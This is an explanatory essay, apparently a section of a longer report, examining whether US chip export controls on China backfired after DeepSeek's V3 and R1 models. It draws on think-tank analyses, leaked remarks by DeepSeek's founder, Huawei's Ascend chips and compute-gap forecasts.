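Better algorithms do not remove the need for compute, because researchers find them by running experiments on chips. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure leaves out the cost of those experiments. DeepSeek's chief executive also thought the company still needed advanced hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem, and that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was.

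## Did cheap Chinese models defeat US chip controls?

People who say the chip controls backfired may mean that the controls failed to stop a Chinese company from building a strong model, that a shortage of chips made Chinese engineers more efficient than they would otherwise have become, or that the controls will eventually leave China ahead of the United States. Commentators in January 2025 switched between these claims without distinguishing them, but one can believe that the controls failed to stop R1 and made DeepSeek more efficient, and still expect them to keep China behind for years.

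Hu's surviving words fit the claim about scarcity best. He raises a Chinese lead only as a possibility, and only Graham and Singer report him saying that sanctions had already failed. No later remark by Hu about chip controls has turned up, so he seems neither to have strengthened the claim nor dropped it. He made AI news in October 2026 for another reason. Koetse reported in the *Eye on Digital China* newsletter that he had published an essay praising China's achievements and forgotten to delete a chatbot's closing offer to check the text for omissions.

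### The chips DeepSeek already had

The controls did not stop DeepSeek from training V3 and R1, but those models are mostly evidence about the first version of the rules, which had a large loophole.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from Allen's think tank, explains how the loophole arose. The October 2022 rules set limits on a chip's processing power and interconnect speed (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Nvidia could still sell a chip that exceeded only one of the limits. Officials assumed that designing such a chip would take years, and that Chinese buyers would have to use the V100, from 2017, until then.

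They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. The company blew tiny electrical fuses on its A100s, which slowed the interconnect but left the processing power intact, and sold the altered chips as the A800. The H800 needed some redesign but served the same purpose. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, although some of the chips had little to do with AI.

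DeepSeek's parent had started buying even earlier. High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before there were any controls. CSIS also reports SemiAnalysis' later estimate of what the two companies owned:

| Chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20, a weaker chip made for China | 30,000 | Yes, at the time |
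| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

If the estimate is right, at least one-sixth of the chips reached China illegally. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, so its silence about them is weak evidence that it had none. But most of the chips were ones that Nvidia had been free to sell.

The day after the share fall, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, discussed the controls in Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*. Winter-Levy thought DeepSeek cast doubt on the most optimistic theory, that the controls could keep China from training any highly capable model, but not on the more modest theory that they slow China down and make it harder to run AI for an entire economy and army. Training one impressive model takes far less computing than serving billions of people.

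Winter-Levy also expected the gap to reopen as American companies installed newer chips. *DeepSeek's success reinforces the case for export controls*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, so the disadvantage of being stuck with old ones grows with time. By that reasoning, the effect should have become visible by about 2026.

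### Scarcity as a teacher

The day after Hu's Weibo post, Brookings published an early American case for his view, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). It argued that companies with almost unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers could not simply add more of the best chips, so they looked for cheaper ways to train. The article predicted that China would "inevitably" learn to make leading-edge chips too, and would then have both the hardware and the better methods.

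The prediction is the weak part, since the article offers no evidence that success is inevitable. The article also points out that Chinese companies could buy controlled chips on a black market or use computers abroad. Those are good reasons to call the controls leaky, but they weaken the main argument that scarcity made companies inventive, because there was less scarcity if the controls were easy to evade.

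The official press made the same case a week later. The Global Times editorial of 5 February called DeepSeek's success proof of the paradox of "sanctions driving innovation". It cited the American economist Tyler Cowen's view that the chip ban had delayed China's access to hardware but forced it to develop more efficient alternatives. The editorial was bolder than Hu, declaring that attempts to suppress Chinese technology were "ultimately doomed to failure". But it also said that DeepSeek was pushing Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to improve, and that one of them might make the next breakthrough.

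DeepSeek's engineering offers good evidence that scarcity mattered. CSIS cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect, the feature Nvidia had degraded in the H800. For example, V3 keeps chips calculating while data moves between them. Other Chinese companies responded in similar ways. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said they had "had to resort to algorithmic and engineering solutions" because they had less compute. His examples include mixture-of-experts designs and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method adopted by the Chinese lab Z.ai that reduces the compute a model needs to process text.

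Liang apparently agrees with Hu about incentives. According to an unofficial translation, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he told investors why American companies are worse at keeping costs down: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". Liang runs a Chinese AI lab, but he was also trying to raise money from the people listening.

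DeepSeek's gains had other causes besides scarcity. High-Flyer came from high-speed trading, where firms spend heavily to save billionths of a second, and it had been tuning its data centres for years before the controls. CSIS considers the gains in line with a long trend and was surprised mainly that they came from a Chinese lab. In January 2026 the chairman of a House committee alleged in a letter that Nvidia had also helped, by giving DeepSeek technical assistance.

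Greater efficiency does not by itself close the gap with a richer rival. As a rough model:

useful computing = number of chips × work done per chip

Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and the Chinese company finds a method that doubles the work each chip does. The American company's advantage shrinks from tenfold to fivefold. If the Chinese company then publishes the method, as DeepSeek does, and the American company adopts it, the advantage is tenfold again. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that such savings usually lead companies to spend "more, not less" on training, because a smarter model is worth so much.

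### What Liang told his investors

Liang had already complained in public about "the embargo on high-end chips" (RAND, *DeepSeek's Lesson*, 2025). He gave a much fuller account in May 2026 at a closed meeting with potential investors that lasted nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic (Feng, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, 2026). It probably is, because DeepSeek suspended a second round of fundraising after the remarks went viral (Stanciuc, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, 2026), which would be an unlikely response to a forgery.

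The business outlet Yicai saw minutes of the meeting. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes Liang as saying that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", and that differences in talent and in the models themselves follow from it. The minutes contain some striking figures:

- DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, and hoped to cut this to between three and six.
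- It had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their computing power.
- It had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.
- The largest models in the world used about 800 billion parameters at each step, against tens of billions for the best Chinese ones.

Allen's judgement of the January 2025 models implied a lag of roughly half a year. If DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind by May 2026, the gap had widened, as Winter-Levy expected. The comparison is crude, because different people made the two estimates. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a range of six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole, so the change may have been much smaller.

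The figure of one-twentieth also needs care. A company that matches its rivals' old results a year or more later benefits from everything the field has learned in between. CSIS cites an estimate by Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Over 12 to 18 months that comes to a factor of between 3 and 5.2, so

20 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 4 and 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 7.

On these assumptions, DeepSeek was about four to seven times as efficient as the general trend would explain. That is still impressive if the minutes are accurate and distillation did not account for part of the gain. The chip count is harder to accept because it conflicts with SemiAnalysis' much larger estimate from early 2025, even though the H20s in that estimate are weak chips.

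Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) describes compute as the one thing keeping China's top labs from catching up, which suggests that US chip controls work. In testimony the month before, David Feith of the Hudson Institute had noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek all describe limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. He argued that the United States should preserve its advantage in chips.

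The Taiwanese site TechNews drew nearly the opposite lesson. Its headline, *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達* (2026), says Liang predicted that Huawei could break free of Nvidia within a year. That reading is partly supported by the Chinese text Jiemian News published as *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). In it, Liang says the moat around CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI developers rely, is collapsing quickly, partly because AI can now write the code for an alternative. According to Yicai's minutes, he considered Huawei's newest system comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price, and expected most of the software problems to be over within a year.

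The two readings are compatible, since chips can be scarce now and plentiful later. But according to the minutes, Huawei's main constraint is production capacity. Its suppliers need chipmaking tools to produce more, and the export rules cover those too. DeepSeek's early models were trained on Nvidia hardware, so they hardly tested the controls on tools.

Money is part of the shortage too. Liang once said that money was never the problem, but according to the minutes, DeepSeek could not afford to train an American-style 800-billion-parameter model even if it spent all of its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing.

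Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. In a remark that ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlighted, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If he meant smuggled ones, chips were still getting past the controls in 2026, and DeepSeek's shortage would have been worse if officials had enforced the controls properly.

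### The turn to Huawei

DeepSeek has since moved some of its work to Chinese hardware. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company said Ascend 950s already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology. Running a trained model on these chips does not show that DeepSeek can train a leading one without Nvidia. ChinaTalk reports that Liang's investors asked more questions about training on domestic chips than about any other topic.

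Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance also plan to shift part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited in 虎嗅网's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026). 虎嗅网 expects their research to suffer in the short term. 36Kr's *DeepSeek造芯，又「气到了」黄仁勋* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has decided to develop its own chip. DeepSeek will need a factory to manufacture it, and a new US rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

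Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the controls had pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang has a motive to blame the controls because he wants to sell chips in China, but the market figures are consistent with his claim. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from over 95% to under 60%. This supports Hu better than anything DeepSeek had done by January 2025, because the United States would find it harder to undo the growth of an entire industry than the success of one model.

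Beijing is also partly responsible for keeping Nvidia chips out of China. According to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, on 8 December 2025 in return for 25% of the revenue. Chinese officials then told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country, and told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, which cites Reuters' sources, says it was unclear whether the officials wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or to bargain with Washington. By late April Nvidia had sold no H200s in China, according to the US commerce secretary.

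So when Liang complained in May about scarce chips, his own government was keeping some of them out. Hu's supporters could reply that Beijing would never have taken such a risk if Washington had not first shown that it could cut off the supply. That is plausible, although the growth in self-sufficiency is measured from 2020, two years before the controls, and China already had its own ambitions for the industry.

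### The gap in computing power

None of this has yet brought China's computing capacity close to America's. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American site that is the world's largest. That estimate compares only two sites, but wider estimates also show a large gap between the countries.

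Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, and tests two policies. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing from large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces the controls strictly, stops smuggling and withdraws permission for the H200. The forecasts depend heavily on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

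| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium treats the growth of Chinese chipmaking as a separate uncertainty, whereas Hu argues that the controls speed it up. A rough test of his claim, based on the table, is to assume that Chinese chipmaking grows quickly under strict enforcement but slowly if Washington makes deals with Beijing. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold either way. The controls would have to speed up Chinese chipmaking even more than that to reduce the lead by 2030, though under strict enforcement the United States would also have given up years of sales to China.

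Washington tightened its controls in November 2026, when the Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Brookings had pointed out the loophole almost two years earlier. 虎嗅网 reports that Huang told Congress there was essentially no difference between a Chinese company using chips remotely in Singapore and owning them. If enforcement holds, Chinese companies will face a more serious shortage than DeepSeek did when it built V3 and R1, and Hu's argument will get a harder test than it had in January 2025.
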